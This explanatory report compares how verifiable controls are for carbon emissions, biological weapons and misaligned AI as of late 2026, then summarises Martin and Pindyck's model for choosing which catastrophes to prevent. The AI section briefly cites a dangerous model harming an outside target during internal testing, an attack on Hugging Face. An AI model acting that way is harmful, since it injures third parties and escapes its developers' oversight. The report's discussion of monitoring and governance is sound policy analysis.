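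### Controls in late 2026

Controls work best when outsiders can check whether people obey them. Carbon dioxide emissions are fairly easy to check, because burning a tonne of coal produces a predictable amount of gas. Work on viruses is much harder to check, because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory. AI is somewhere in between, because large data centres are easy to see but nobody can yet inspect a system and be sure what goals it has learned.

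#### Carbon emissions

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge, updates it every five years and reports its emissions. Experts review the reports, but countries face no penalty for missing their targets. Researchers can check the figures for fossil fuels against records of fuel use, and partly against satellite measurements. Emissions from forests and farms are much less certain. Because we already know roughly how much countries emit, the main failure is in what they pledge and how far they carry it out.

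Countries have struggled to agree on fossil fuels at the yearly climate conferences. At COP30 in Brazil in 2025, more than 80 countries supported a formal roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, but UN News (2025) reported that negotiators dropped it from the text in the final hours. The agreed outcome referred only indirectly to a promise countries had made two years earlier.

The next climate conference, COP31, ended without an overall agreement. According to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), governments negotiated in Antalya, Türkiye, for almost 50 hours past the deadline. The final draft did not explicitly mention fossil fuels but kept references to carbon capture, which opponents feared would justify continued fossil fuel production. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected, and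 the draft failed because decisions need consensus.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for the advocacy group Third World Network in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for threatening to walk out. They say many developing countries would have accepted the draft despite its weaknesses on finance. A Greenpeace representative said countries had stopped a bad deal but that leaving without one was still a failure.

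Countries at the conference did agree on 36 other items, including new arrangements for a fund that helps poor countries adapt, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. But they could not agree on guidance about what national pledges should contain. They also failed to agree on a baseline for an earlier promise to triple adaptation finance by 2035, so nobody can verify whether they have kept that promise.

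Carbon pricing depends less on worldwide agreement. The World Bank estimated in 2025 that carbon taxes and trading schemes covered about 28% of global emissions. In the European Union's scheme, companies must hold a permit for each tonne they emit, independent auditors check their emissions figures, and companies without enough permits pay a fine. Emissions from the power stations and factories in the scheme have fallen by about half since 2005, though cheaper renewable energy and other policies also helped.

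A country with a high carbon price may lose factories to countries without one. The European Union therefore charges importers for the emissions from making goods such as steel and cement. The charge gives other countries a reason to price carbon themselves, but many poorer ones see it as a trade barrier. Chatterjee and Kung list the charge among the issues that divided the conference.

#### Engineered viruses

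The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Members are supposed to report each year on relevant laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many don't, and nobody routinely checks the reports that are sent. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system until the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose commercial secrets without catching countries determined to cheat. The Soviet programme had already shown that a country could violate the treaty on a huge scale for years.

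The treaty has still had some effect. No government now openly claims a right to biological weapons, so a country that wants them has to work in secret, which is slower and more expensive. The treaty also requires members to stop people in their territory from making such weapons, although national laws vary widely.

Screening DNA orders is a more practical way to stop private attackers. Many large companies that make DNA voluntarily compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Outsiders can verify this screening by placing test orders. When researchers at MIT did so in 2023, 36 of 38 companies supplied fragments of the 1918 influenza virus that good screening should have stopped. Voluntary screening also puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because checks cost money and customers can go elsewhere. As AI gets better at designing viruses, companies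 will have to recognise dangerous sequences that don't closely match any on their lists.

Rules on risky research have been unstable. In May 2025 President Trump ordered American officials to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had written a new policy, and to revise the rules on DNA screening. They missed both deadlines. American rules have also worked mainly through conditions on government grants, so they have much less effect on privately funded laboratories. A funding agency can read a proposal before the work starts, but it cannot easily check what the laboratory does afterwards.

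#### Misaligned AI

The main AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the abilities that would make a system dangerous and the safeguards each ability would require. These frameworks sometimes change what a company does. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest risk level for cyberattacks and limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported.

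Each AI company writes its own safety framework and can weaken it. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is an example of the competition problem, since a company that pauses alone takes the whole loss while everyone shares the benefit.

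The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them for violations. Officials can demand documents and test a model themselves, so compliance is easier to verify than it would be with a voluntary promise. But the Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, and a dangerous model could do harm during internal testing, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The EU has also postponed separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

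The United States has relied more on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Auditors could check whether a company follows its own procedures, but not whether a model is aligned, because nobody has a reliable test for that. A company that broke the accord would face no legal penalty.

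Amodei went further in his call to pace development, proposing to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step and OpenAI promised to match it. The other two are much harder because they require rivals to trust one another. China and the United States have agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither has agreed to limit development.

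OpenAI paused some training after incidents in 2026, which shows that a company can stop voluntarily but not that a government could make every company stop. Inspectors could probably detect a very large training run by counting chips and measuring a data centre's electricity use. They would have more trouble telling whether the run was dangerous, and copies of a finished model can run in many places at once.

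### Choosing which catastrophes to avert

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a government can choose the wrong policies if it assesses expensive ways of preventing catastrophes one at a time and adopts each one whose benefit exceeds its cost. Paying to prevent one catastrophe leaves a society with less to spend on preventing another, and it also changes how much the second policy is worth.

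In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve a society's future consumption unless it acts. Consumption is 1 today and would be 1 later if neither struck, or 0.25 if both did. They measure welfare as

welfare = −(1 ÷ consumption today + 1 ÷ consumption later),

so a loss hurts more when people are already poor, and a number closer to zero is better. Preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, both today and later.

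| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

The society does best by preventing only one of the two catastrophes, although each policy passes an ordinary cost-benefit test on its own. While it faces both, it would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to prevent either one, which is more than the 35% cost. Once it has prevented one, the future looks less bleak, and it would give up only 33% to prevent the other, which is less than the cost. For the same reason, it would give up 60% to prevent both, which is less than the 80% reached by adding the two separate amounts.

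Starting with the most valuable policy and working down the list can also fail. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes in which a society that could prevent only one should choose the first, but the best policy overall is to prevent only the other two. A government therefore has to compare combinations of policies.

They also apply the method to seven real dangers, using numbers they describe as rough: a very severe natural virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. They assume that a climate catastrophe has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, would cut consumption by 20% on average, and would cost 4% of consumption to prevent. Which dangers society should prevent depends on how much more a dollar is worth to people who have become poor. If halving consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable, society should prevent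 five of the dangers and accept earthquakes and climate change, even though preventing the climate catastrophe alone would be worth 4.8% of consumption, more than it would cost. If halving consumption makes an extra dollar 16 times as valuable, society should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

These results don't justify ignoring climate change. The inputs are uncertain, and Martin and Pindyck point out that the yearly chance of a climate catastrophe will probably rise. Governments can also reduce a danger without eliminating it. The results matter most for policies that take up a noticeable share of the economy, such as replacing the world's energy system or giving up years of growth from AI. Screening DNA orders costs so little in comparison that a government can judge it almost entirely on its own merits.

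Martin and Pindyck do not include AI among their seven dangers, and adding it would require a different model. They assume that people survive each catastrophe with less to consume, which usually makes preventing the others more valuable. A risk of extinction makes preventing the others less valuable. If there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone before 2060, the expected benefit after 2060 of preventing any other danger falls by 10%, because there might be nobody left to benefit.
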